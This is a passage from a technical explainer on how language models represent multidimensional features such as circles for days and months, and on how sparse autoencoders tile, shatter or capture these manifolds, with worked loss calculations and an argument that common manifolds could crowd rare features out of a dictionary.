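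Engels and colleagues also placed points inside and outside the circle, and concluded from Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day. All of this is good evidence that the circle carries the information used in the task, but weaker evidence that the days form a continuum, because in ordinary text the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. However, they did find that "very early" on a given day moved the activation in layer 30 of Mistral towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the following day.

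It is unclear how common multidimensional features are. In a ranking of 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents by the two irreducibility scores, the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th, but few of the other high-scoring clusters were interpretable. The method may have missed multidimensional features, most of them may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

### Colours, years, ages and temperatures

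Bhalla and colleagues studied a wider range of concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They filled templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different values, recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token, and plotted the principal components.

| Concept | Number of prompts | Shape reported |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl), with hue running around it |
| Years | 199 | helix |
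| Ages | 99 | line |
| Temperatures | 150 | line |
| Days, at various times | 420 | circle |

The temperature template ends with the token "outside", so the temperature found there is not just the embedding of the number. "Line" describes the topology, an ordered set with two ends, so the plotted shapes can still be curved. A straight line through the origin would be an ordinary single-direction feature.

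To test whether the shapes affect the model's output, they divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the activations in each bin. They placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between consecutive averages. Then they shifted the activation of a prompt from the middle of the range to each point in turn and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". They report that the outputs changed smoothly and predictably, and illustrate this with plots.

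Smooth change alone is weak evidence for a manifold. A model's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations, so moving gradually between any two points changes the probabilities gradually, even if the points represent unrelated features. A stricter test would leave out the middle bins, fit a curve to the others, and check whether the curve still passes through points that produce "chilly" and "nice".

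### A circle made from twelve correlated features

The shape of a set of activations may not show whether it came from one feature or many. *Manifold Steering* cites several studies, including Prieto et al. (2026), for the view that training data statistics shape the geometry of representations. A short calculation shows how correlations alone can produce a circle.

Suppose there are twelve one-dimensional features, one for each month. They have equal variance, adjacent months have a correlation of 0.5, and all other pairs have none. By symmetry, the principal components are waves around the calendar, and a wave with k cycles per year has variance 1 + cos(30°·k). The largest, at 2, is the one with k = 0, in which all the months rise and fall together. Next come a cosine and a sine with one cycle each, at 1.87. The best linear compression into three dimensions keeps these three, and month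 number j gets a direction proportional to

(1, √2·cos(30°·j), √2·sin(30°·j)).

The months lie on a circle in two dimensions, and a third dimension measures how strongly any month is present. Engels and colleagues saw this arrangement in GPT-2. The first principal component of their clusters was an intensity direction, and the circle usually appeared in the second and third components, so they compare the shape to a cone. Two more dimensions would make the circle ripple by adding waves that complete two cycles over the twelve months.

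The manifolds in language models could be seen as only bundles of correlated directions in a space with a limited number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent for the character counts, which can be described as many discrete features or as one curve. Olah also thinks that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but he finds the manifold description more natural if the representation is continuous. His example is "midnight on Tuesday", which lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

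The result for "very late" on a given day fits that criterion, but a bundle could also produce it. A strong Monday feature and a weak Tuesday feature add up to a vector between the two days. In a plane, this sum is indistinguishable from an in-between value on a circle, because intensity can account for any difference in length. On a rippled curve, the two can differ in direction. If the days followed the four-dimensional loop above, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would be about 10 degrees from the average of the Monday and Tuesday vectors.

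Combining two values gives a clearer test. In the plane, the sum of the vectors for January and March points exactly at February. Suppose we put that sum, including everything outside the plane, into the prompt "Four months from … is". A model that reads a position on a circle should answer June, while one with separate features for January and March should split its answer between May and July. Engels and colleagues ran a similar experiment by moving points around the plane, but they had averaged out the rest of the activation, where separate month features would show up.

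If June is the model's top answer, the months may still have started out as twelve correlated features during training. The correlations would then explain how the circle formed, but the later layers would use the circle as one feature.

### Animals described by fifty variables

A thought experiment from online discussions of sparse autoencoders illustrates the opposite problem, in which shared variables look like many separate features. In it, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its last thirty layers draw an animal from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on activations from the second half might have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Yet nothing in the second half depends on the category "giraffe". Given suitable values for the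 fifty numbers, it would draw a unicorn even if the network's training data contained none.

There are at least three ways to count the network's features: as fifty one-dimensional features, as one fifty-dimensional feature, or as one feature for every kind of animal. The test for irreducibility doesn't settle which count is right, because its result depends on which animals appear in the data. If size and furriness varied independently, the test could separate them. But real animals come in species, so the variables are correlated, and the test could find one irreducible feature even if the drawing layers use each number separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no intervention.

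Changing one number at a time would be more informative. If raising furriness adds fur and changes nothing else in the drawing, furriness is a separate feature, even if it correlates strongly with size in the data. If the drawing makes sense only when several numbers change together, those numbers are better treated as coordinates of one feature.

Unlike the drawing network, a language model handles many subjects, but only a few at a time. Its fifty animal variables might all be active in a text about animals and inactive otherwise. They would then be sparse as a group but dense within it, and the formula x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ) can represent them with a single fifty-dimensional term.

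## How an autoencoder spreads its latents over a manifold

Four latents can rebuild every point on a circle, with two pointing in opposite directions along each axis of its plane. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, and found that adding more latents still lowered the loss slightly. It could take dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. In dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents, the directions spread out around the circle and each latent fired on its own arc, with shorter arcs in larger dictionaries.

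### Why more latents lower the loss on a circle

Since four latents can already rebuild the circle exactly, the extra ones must be saving on the L1 penalty. A worked idealisation shows how much they could save. Suppose n latents have evenly spaced directions of length one, the circle has radius one, and the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly. Each of these two directions lies at an angle of π/n from the line halfway between them. If the point lies at an angle φ from that line, the latent values p and q must satisfy

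(p + q)·cos(π/n) = cos φ,

because the reconstruction and the point must extend equally far along the halfway line. The L1 cost is p + q, which is 1 for a point directly on a latent and rises to 1/cos(π/n) midway between two latents. Averaged over the circle, it is

tan(π/n) / (π/n) ≈ 1 + π²/(3n²).

The average sparsity penalty can't fall below 1, and the excess over 1 shrinks as 1/n², so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of it. With four latents, the penalty at a point is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, where θ is the point's angle from an axis. Averaging this over all angles gives 4/π, or about 1.273, which independently matches the formula.

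For more than four latents, a ReLU encoder can't produce these values exactly. An exact code needs each latent's value to peak sharply at the latent's own direction, but a ReLU latent's response around the circle is a rounded bump. For example, if eight latents have arcs that end at their neighbours' directions, and their values are right for points directly on a latent, the reconstruction midway between two latents is 37 percent too long. Lowering all the values a little removes most of this error.

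To allow for this, the last column of the table gives the total loss for a ReLU encoder with a penalty weight of 0.1 and hand-chosen arcs that extend 90, 45 and 30 degrees on each side of the latent. Both columns are calculated, not measured on a trained autoencoder.

| Latents | Average L1 cost of exact reconstruction | Total loss with a ReLU encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.11 |
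| 24 | 1.006 | 0.10 |

With no latents the loss would be 1, so the first four latents account for nearly all of the reduction. The next twenty reduce the loss by about 0.02, which could still lower the average loss more than a latent for a rare feature would if the circle is common enough.

### Spheres and shells

An autoencoder can use far more latents on a higher-dimensional sphere than on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on spheres of various dimensions, with a penalty weight of 0.1. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss had not levelled off by 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents fell roughly as n^(−0.05), where n is the number of latents. At that rate, doubling the number of latents lowers the loss by about 3 percent, and going from 100 to 10,000 lowers it by about 21 percent.

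The reasoning for the circle suggests that adding latents can reduce the L1 penalty further on a higher-dimensional sphere, but more slowly. In a space of d dimensions, a pair of opposite latents along each axis can reconstruct every point, but the average L1 penalty rises with d, from 1.27 in a plane to 1.5 in three dimensions and 2.33 in eight. The limit for very fine tiling is still 1, so the possible reduction grows with d. However, halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes twice as many latents on a circle and about 128 times as many on the seven-dimensional surface of a ball in eight dimensions.

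Every point on these spheres has length one, as if the feature always had the same intensity. Michaud and colleagues also sampled points from shells, where the length varied between 0.5 and 2. On shells, the loss levelled off early, at about two latents per dimension. The researchers think the autoencoders had learned a basis for the space, with two latents per axis, one for each direction, because a latent's value can't be negative. JumpReLU autoencoders showed the same difference between spheres and shells.

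Shells are probably the more realistic case, because a feature's intensity varies from text to text. Michaud and colleagues think this result is probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds absorb many latents.

### Why one threshold can't suit every radius

The plateau has a plausible geometric explanation, although the shell experiments didn't test it directly. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when one linear function of the activation exceeds a threshold, so it fires throughout a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The arc that this boundary cuts from a circle depends on the circle's radius.

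In the earlier example, eight latents each fire within 45 degrees of their own direction at radius 1, so each has a threshold of cos 45°, or 0.71, along that direction. At radius 2 each latent fires within 69 degrees, so more latents fire at once and the benefit of short arcs shrinks. At radius 0.5 no point reaches any latent's threshold, so the autoencoder reconstructs nothing.

A latent is active over the same arc at every radius only if its threshold is zero, and that arc is half the circle. With zero thresholds, the average L1 penalty per unit of length is 4/π for any even number of evenly spaced latents from four upwards, so extra latents don't reduce it. The loss should therefore level off at four latents in a plane, which matches the observed plateau of two latents per dimension. This doesn't rule out a better arrangement that mixes several thresholds, but the trained autoencoders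 didn't learn one.

Whether tiling is worthwhile may depend largely on how widely intensity varies. If the radius ranged only from 0.9 to 1.1, a latent that fires within 30 degrees at radius 1 would fire within 16 degrees at 0.9 and 38 degrees at 1.1. Some tiling might still be worthwhile in that case. The published experiments cover only a single radius and a fourfold range of radii.

Michaud and colleagues also say they are unsure how scaling would work for a rippled curve. If the plateau of two latents per dimension held for such a curve, Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts, which lie almost entirely within six dimensions, would take about 12 latents. That is more than a circle in a plane needs, but far fewer than the 150 counts.

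A simpler experiment also shows the limits of half-spaces. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) places six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner clusters inside it, so any half-space that contains the centre of an inner cluster also contains the centre of at least one outer cluster. A latent's F1 score for a cluster is 1 if the latent fires on all of the cluster's points and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had latents that scored 1 on an outer cluster, but none that scored above 0.5 on an inner one.

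### Encoders in which latents compete

Hindupur and colleagues argue that choosing an encoder means assuming that concepts have a particular geometry. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle, and it works best if they all have the same number of dimensions.

Angle matters because TopK keeps only the k largest values. If we ignore offsets, doubling an activation's length doubles every latent's value, so TopK keeps the same latents at every radius. The latents therefore fire in wedges that start at the origin, which avoids the obstacle that thresholds create on a shell.

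Whether a TopK autoencoder would then tile the shell depends on k. If k is 1, each point gets its nearest latent, so tiling reduces the error. The average squared error is 18 percent of the squared length with four latents, 5 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with 24, whatever the radius. If k is 2 or more and the circle is the only feature present, four latents already give zero error. More latents would bring no benefit, because TopK has no L1 penalty for them to reduce.

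In a language model, the k active latents must represent everything in an input. If fine tiling lets one latent represent a point on the circle that would otherwise take two, the second can represent something else. There would then be a reason to tile even when k is much larger than 2. This is an inference, because Michaud and colleagues tested shells only with ReLU and JumpReLU.

An iterative encoder would also avoid the plateau if it searched for the code with the lowest L1 penalty. It can use the exact two-neighbour code at every radius, because scaling the point scales both latent values by the same factor. The 1/n² saving for the circle would then apply to a shell as well. Matching pursuit, another iterative method, repeatedly picks the latent that best matches the remaining error. Its choices also depend only on angle, but after two or three steps in a plane, little error is left for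 extra latents to remove. The plateau is therefore better attributed to a shell combined with a particular kind of encoder than to the shell alone.

TopK has its own weakness, because a single value of k may not suit all the data. Hindupur and colleagues tested autoencoders on five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A TopK autoencoder explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used different numbers of latents for different clusters and explained more than 80 percent of the variance in nearly all of them. The results were similar on activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of k.

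The same work introduced SpaDE, an autoencoder whose latents compete by distance. Each latent has a reference point in activation space, and the nearest points receive positive weights that add to one. In the experiment with six clusters, it had latents that scored 1.0 on both inner and outer clusters. But those clusters never occurred together, and Bhalla and colleagues proved a limitation of this approach when manifolds are added together. If a text mentions both a month and a weekday, its activation is the sum of a point on each circle, and a nearby reference point encodes the pair. Covering every pair separately would take 84 reference points, while giving each month and each weekday its own latent would take 19. In their proof, the two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, and the second stays at least a distance δ from the origin. If the reference points cover the sums to within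 ε, each must lie at least δ − ε away from the first manifold.

### When accurate reconstruction implies capture

The alternative to tiling is subspace capture. Formally, a dictionary captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed group S of latents, no larger than a set limit, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)·Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold.

The sum runs over the latents in S, Dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and zᵢ(x) is its value. Bhalla and colleagues gave conditions under which accurate reconstruction guarantees this. The manifold must lie in a flat space of k dimensions, and the dictionary must contain k latents that span that space. (In this theorem k is a dimension, not the number of active latents.) The dictionary must also be incoherent, which means that no two of its directions overlap much. If μ is the largest dot product in size between any two of them, the condition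 is

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so any two latents in the dictionary must point at least 70 degrees apart but not in nearly opposite directions. For a manifold in four dimensions, the limit is 1/7.

The proof compares an exact code for a point, which uses only the k spanning latents, with the autoencoder's code, which has an error of at most λ (here an error bound rather than a penalty weight). The difference between the two codes therefore decodes to a vector of length at most λ. In an incoherent dictionary, different groups of latents can't easily replace one another, so the autoencoder's code can place only a small total weight on latents outside the spanning group. Dropping those latents adds an error proportional to λ, and the constant of proportionality grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

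A circle tiled with 24 latents violates the condition, because neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.97, far above the limit of 1/3 in absolute value. The four-latent basis violates it too, because opposite directions have a dot product of −1. The theorem assumes an idealised encoder, based on matching pursuit, that can give latents negative values, so two latents can span a plane. ReLU and TopK autoencoders with nonnegative values need at least three latents in the plane to surround the origin, and among any three directions in a plane, some pair has a dot product of at least 1/2 in absolute value. The theorem therefore never applies to an autoencoder that captures a circle around the origin with nonnegative latents in the circle's plane.

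This account also assumes that the spanning latents exist and doesn't show whether training will produce them. It is more useful as a description of what could go wrong than as a guarantee about trained dictionaries.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder can fail to capture a manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions rarely fire together. In dilution, several latents fire on each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. In both cases, no small fixed group of latents is enough to capture the manifold.

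| Regime | Latents used for the manifold | Which latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as its ambient dimension | The same group on every point |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few for each region |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping groups that change along the manifold |

The circle covered by 24 latents, each firing on a short arc, is nearly a case of shattering. If each latent instead covered five months, about ten would fire for any given month, and the circle would be diluted. The four-latent basis is only loosely a case of capture, because the four latents together rebuild the circle but at most two fire at once.

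Capture needs enough latents to span the ambient space, however large or detailed the manifold is, whereas the number of latents in a shattered representation grows with the manifold's size and intrinsic dimension.

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from 48 known manifolds, with six variants of each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every evaluation input was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million inputs, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

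To compute their capture score for each manifold, they greedily pick a few latents whose directions best explain it, discard the values of all the others, and measure how much of the manifold's variance the remaining values reconstruct. The number of latents picked stays within two of the manifold's ambient dimension. Scores were highest near k = 4. At lower k, the manifolds were shattered across latents shared with unrelated manifolds. At high k, they were diluted, as Bhalla and colleagues also report for Llama 3.1 8B.

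*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of these researchers work, places dilution between shattering and capture in terms of how much different points share latents. As k rises, however, the order is shattering, capture, then dilution.

With k = 4, four latents are active on a whole input. Each input contains four manifolds, so on average one latent is active per manifold. One latent can't reconstruct a general point on a circle, let alone a torus. The manifolds have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten active latents.

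A high capture score might therefore partly reflect coarse tiling. Suppose four latents sit at right angles around a circle, and only the nearest one fires at each point. Together they reconstruct 82 percent of the circle's variance, so the group would get a high capture score even though each latent covers only a quarter of the circle.

A separate analysis in the same work grouped latents by which ones fire together or exclude each other. These groups matched the true manifolds most clearly when k was about 8 to 16, closer to the roughly ten dimensions that four manifolds occupy. The best sparsity level thus depends on the measure, and k = 4 shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

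The dilution at high k occurs because TopK can keep up to k latents active even when fewer would do, and its reconstruction loss doesn't penalize spreading one point over several similar latents. A shortage of latents isn't the cause, because a positive and a negative latent for every dimension of all 48 manifolds would take only about 250 of the 512.

The benchmark doesn't establish how TopK behaves on shells, because each circle and sphere in it has a single radius. Its flat disks do vary in radius, so a simple first test would be to compare how many latents TopK uses for the disks and for the circles.

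### Selecting whole subspaces

Another solution is to have the encoder select small blocks of dictionary directions instead of individual directions. The block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) select or shrink each block as a whole. Values within an active block can be positive or negative, and no threshold applies to them individually. Requiring nonnegative values would confine the block to a cone instead of the full subspace.

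One version of the method penalizes the length of each block's code instead of the sum of its values. A block with two perpendicular directions can then reconstruct every point on the circle with a penalty of exactly 1, the limit that single latents only approach as their number grows. Adding a second block would not reduce the penalty at any radius, so this version removes the L1 penalty's incentive to tile the circle.

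Fel and colleagues tested three versions on sums of known manifolds. They matched each manifold to the block that best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the manifold's variance that block rebuilt. The block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of an ideal reference, while a TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53. The test favours blocks, because a single direction can't rebuild a curved manifold however good the rest of the dictionary is. It shows that one block can hold a whole manifold, but an ordinary dictionary may still contain the same information.

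*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that block-sparse featurizers still suffer to some extent from feature splitting, where several units share one feature, and from composition, where one unit represents a combination of features. It proposes a different block selection rule, Tournament Top-K, and reports that this significantly reduces splitting. The researcher must also choose the block size in advance. Fel and colleagues note that reconstruction alone favours large blocks, so they chose the size by how compactly the whole dictionary describes the activations.

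## Why covering common manifolds could crowd out rare features

A latent used to tile a circle more finely can't be used for another feature. Michaud and colleagues treat this as the problem of dividing a dictionary's N latents among features of different frequencies so that training loss is as low as possible. If extra latents on a common manifold keep lowering the loss, the best division may leave rare features with no latents, and enlarging the dictionary may add few new features.

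### Splitting the loss by feature

Suppose feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and lies in its own subspace of activation space. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Each latent belongs to one feature and fires only when that feature is present.
- A latent's direction lies inside its feature's subspace.
- The subspaces of different features are perpendicular.
- Training finds the division of latents with the lowest loss.

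Perpendicular subspaces allow the use of Pythagoras's theorem: the squared error on an activation is the sum of the squared errors on the features present. The L1 penalty also splits, because it is a sum over latents and each latent belongs to one feature. An absent feature costs nothing, since none of its latents fire. The average loss is therefore

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … , with n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

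Here nᵢ is the number of latents given to feature i, and the loss curve Lᵢ(nᵢ) gives the loss remaining on feature i when that feature is present.

In the previous section's arithmetic, going from 4 to 24 latents on a circle lowered the loss by about 0.02, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1. If months appear in 1 percent of inputs, those twenty extra latents lower the average loss by 0.0002. Using them for twenty single-direction features that each appear in one input in 10,000 would lower it by about 0.0018, nine times as much. But if each of those features appears in only one input in a million, the reduction is 0.000018, and using the latents on the circle lowers the loss more.

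The sum depends on a penalty that adds up latent by latent, as L0 and L1 penalties do. A TopK autoencoder has a fixed budget of k active latents, which all the features in an input share, so its loss doesn't split in this way. The argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to dictionaries like the one Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

### When one latent is enough

The simplest case is the earlier one, where all features are discrete (single-direction, on-or-off). The best dictionary then covers the N most common features, and D(N) = N. If every feature has strength 1, adding the first latent for a feature lowers that feature's loss from 1 to λ, the penalty for firing that latent.

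Suppose feature frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank. A larger α makes rare features rarer. At α = 0.7, the 1,000th most common feature is about 126,000 times less common than the first. The loss that more latents could remove is proportional to the summed frequencies of the missing features, which falls as N^−α. Michaud and colleagues point out that this agrees with observations of real dictionaries. A dictionary's loss falls smoothly as a power of N, and Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

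### When every loss curve falls slowly

Suppose every feature has the loss curve L(n) = n^−β. At β = 2, doubling a feature's latents removes three quarters of its loss. At β = 0.05, about the slope measured on higher-dimensional spheres, doubling them removes only about 3 percent.

To find the best division, treat the nᵢ as continuous and minimise the sum of the pᵢnᵢ^−β while holding the total at N. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each nᵢ to zero gives

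β·pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β) = μ.

The left side is the amount by which one more latent for feature i would lower the loss. At the optimum this amount is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ = κ·i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β),

where κ is the number of latents on the most common feature. For rare features the formula gives less than one latent, so we cut the list off at the rank D where it gives exactly one. That means κ = D^γ, and the budget becomes

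N = κ·(1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ).

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets keeps growing, approximately as D^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Substituting κ = D^γ gives N ≈ D/(1−γ), or

D(N) ≈ N·(β−α)/(1+β).

The number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents.

If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant Z however many features are included. The most common feature then keeps a fixed share 1/Z of all latents, so κ = N/Z and

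D(N) ≈ (N/Z)^((1+β)/(1+α)).

Because the exponent is less than 1, D(N)/N tends to zero. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. In the borderline case α = β, D(N) grows roughly as N/ln N, so D(N)/N still tends to zero, but very slowly.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.7, or about 0.62. Using 100 times more latents then recovers only about 17 times more features. The table uses the formulas above with α = 0.7.

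| Latents | Features found at β = 2 | Features found at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,400 | 180 |
| 1 million | 430,000 | 3,100 |
| 100 million | 43 million | 53,000 |

In the right-hand column, the most common feature gets about 45 percent of the latents, the next gets 15 percent, and the one after that gets 8 percent. The exact counts depend on the convention of giving the last feature one latent, but the growth rates don't.

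Even when the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, the gap between the two can be large. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.8, the fraction of latents that capture new features, (β−α)/(1+β), is under 6 percent in a very large dictionary. More than 94 percent of the latents would be additional latents for features already found. The threshold between the regimes is therefore useful for predicting how the gap changes with dictionary size, but much less useful for predicting how large it is.

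The training loss would not reveal the problem either, because it falls as a power of N in both regimes, as N^−α when the number of features found keeps pace with N and as N^−β when it doesn't. In the example with 100 million latents and β = 0.05, features without any latent account for less than 0.1 percent of the remaining loss, and the 53,000 features found account for about 99.97 percent of all feature occurrences. Crowding out therefore leaves a large number of distinct features unfound, but they appear so rarely that the loss matters mainly to someone looking for a particular rare feature or trying to list every feature.

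### One manifold among discrete features

The curve n^−β equals 1 when n = 1, which is also the loss with no latents, so a feature's first latent doesn't reduce the loss under this curve. But for a discrete feature, the first latent removes nearly all of the loss. Using the slow curve for every feature therefore makes discovering new features look less worthwhile than it probably is.

Michaud and colleagues also ran a numerical simulation that avoids this. The most common feature was a manifold whose loss curve fell slowly, and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents recovered only about 3 million features.

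The size of this result can be checked by hand for β = 0.05. In units of the top feature's frequency, adding a latent to a manifold that has n latents reduces the loss by 0.05·n^−1.05, and adding one for the discrete feature of rank D reduces it by D^−1.5. With 100 million latents in total, the two reductions are equal when about 97 million latents are on the manifold and about 2.9 million represent discrete features. The same calculation gives about 3,500 discrete features for a dictionary of 10,000 latents and 110,000 for one of a million, so the discovered fraction drops from 35 percent to 11 percent to 3 percent as the dictionary grows. For large N, the growth exponent is again (1+β)/(1+α). A single manifold is enough to produce the effect if the feature is common and its loss falls slowly as latents are added.

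The preference for the manifold is also strong. With a million latents already on the manifold, adding the next 96 million there reduces loss about 100 times as much as assigning each of them to the next most common discrete feature.

### What came from Brill's model of neural scaling

The allocation argument is adapted from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which tried to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power law as they get larger. Brill modelled the space of possible data as a lattice whose sites are occupied at random, as in percolation theory. Neighbouring occupied sites form clusters, and a network can handle all the points in one cluster with the same function. At a critical density, cluster sizes follow a power law. A network must divide its N units of capacity among the clusters, and the loss on a cluster given n units falls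 as n^(−c/m), where m is the cluster's intrinsic dimension and c depends on the kind of network.

Michaud and colleagues replaced clusters with features, units of capacity with latents and c/m with β. They kept the power-law frequencies, the rule that the next unit must be equally useful everywhere, the cutoff rank and the two regimes. Brill uses percolation theory to derive α = 1 and m = 4 for high-dimensional data. For a generic function and a network of ReLU units, c is 4, so c/m is also 1 and Brill's model is on the boundary between the regimes. Michaud and colleagues leave α and β open because percolation theory doesn't describe the activations of a trained model.

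The loss is also a sum for different reasons in the two models. In Brill's model, each input belongs to exactly one cluster, so the losses add up without further assumptions. An activation contains many features at once, so the autoencoder version has to assume that the features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. These assumptions are the weakest part of the argument.

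Brill's experiments offer limited support for the autoencoder version. They used nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters. With 500 units of capacity, Brill tried 2,000 random combinations of cutoff and allocation exponent, and the best ones lay close to the predicted optimum. But the program knew which cluster each point belonged to, and Brill set the allocation by hand, so the result confirms where the optimum is but doesn't show that training would reach it. *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) addresses that question more directly, using small trained networks, and conjectures that they keep constant ratios between the numbers of neurons assigned to different subtasks. The formula nᵢ = κ·i^−γ also implies constant ratios, since only κ depends on N. This agreement is encouraging, although neurons in a network and latents in an autoencoder have different training objectives.

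*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) has since added a hierarchy of latent variables to the percolation model. It leaves to future work whether such data would reproduce known failures of sparse autoencoders.

### If the subspaces overlap

The argument is supposed to matter at the scale of the simulation, which involves millions of features. Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 dimensions, so the subspaces cannot all be perpendicular, and the question is whether small overlaps do much harm. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Even after a procedure that pushes the directions apart, their overlap is about 0.15 by the benchmark's own measure. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded.

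Overlap adds cross terms to the loss, because the error on one feature is no longer perpendicular to the error on another. If the errors point in unrelated directions, these terms mostly cancel. A larger effect probably comes through the encoder, which receives a point on the circle together with interference from everything else on the input. The earlier rough estimate for Gemma 2 2B put the typical interference at 0.19. On a circle of radius one, that shifts the apparent angle by about 11 degrees. A linear encoder couldn't reliably distinguish tiles much narrower than this, so adding latents beyond about 30 would help little. This rough calculation suggests that overlap flattens the loss curve of a circle and so weakens the case for crowding out.

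Overlap also has the opposite effect, making rare features even less likely to get their own latents. The directions of a large dictionary span the whole activation space, so latents for other features can reconstruct part of a feature that has no latent. Giving that feature its own latent then reduces the loss by less than it would in the model.

### If latents serve several features

Michaud and colleagues say that feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature represents part of what a more general latent would otherwise represent, violates their assumptions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that features must sometimes share latents even in a perfectly trained dictionary. Dorrell proves that, at an optimum of the L1 objective with an ideal encoder, no latent fires only when another is active. "Letters in base64" occurs only within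 "base64" (a way of writing data as text), so the two can't each have their own latent. The broad latent has to split into narrower ones for letters, digits and so on, each of which carries both the broad feature and a narrow one.

Sharing latents can reduce the number needed to cover a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that most of the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoders they examined had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit of a year, which fire every ten years. About 20 decades and 10 digits are enough to tell 199 years apart, so around 30 latents could replace 199 separate tiles. The digit latents might also help represent ages or page numbers. If latents are shared in these ways, the manifolds would take fewer latents than the model predicts and leave more for rare features.

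Other kinds of sharing make the shortfall worse without involving a manifold. The L1 penalty can favour a latent for a common pair of features, as in the earlier example with three directions in a plane, even when the two features are perpendicular. If "French" and "legal" are both present at strength 1, a single latent halfway between them incurs a penalty of about 1.41λ instead of 2λ, and a ReLU encoder can make it fire only when both are present. At λ = 0.1, this reduces the loss by 0.059 each time the pair occurs. A first latent for a rare discrete feature reduces the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. A latent for the pair therefore reduces the total loss more than one for the rare feature if the pair is more than about 15 times as common, which must be true of a great many pairs.

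So D(N) = N can fail in the discrete case even if the subspaces are perpendicular and training is perfect. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature, which rules out combination latents. It can therefore show that manifolds are sufficient to cause a gap, but not that they caused the gap in a real dictionary.

### If the loss curves flatten

The pathological regime requires the loss to keep falling as latents are added to a manifold, up to about the number of latents in the dictionary. The measurements on spheres stop at 10,000 latents, while the simulation follows a power law to around 97 million. If the curve went flat at 10,000, one manifold would take up at most 10,000 of the 100 million latents, and it would take thousands of similar manifolds to make a visible difference.

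On shells, where intensity varies, the curves flatten so early that four latents would be enough to cover a circle. Even if every feature were a circle, D(N), the number of features that N latents recover, would be N/4, and that fraction wouldn't shrink as N grew. This failure weakens the conclusion more than any of the others.

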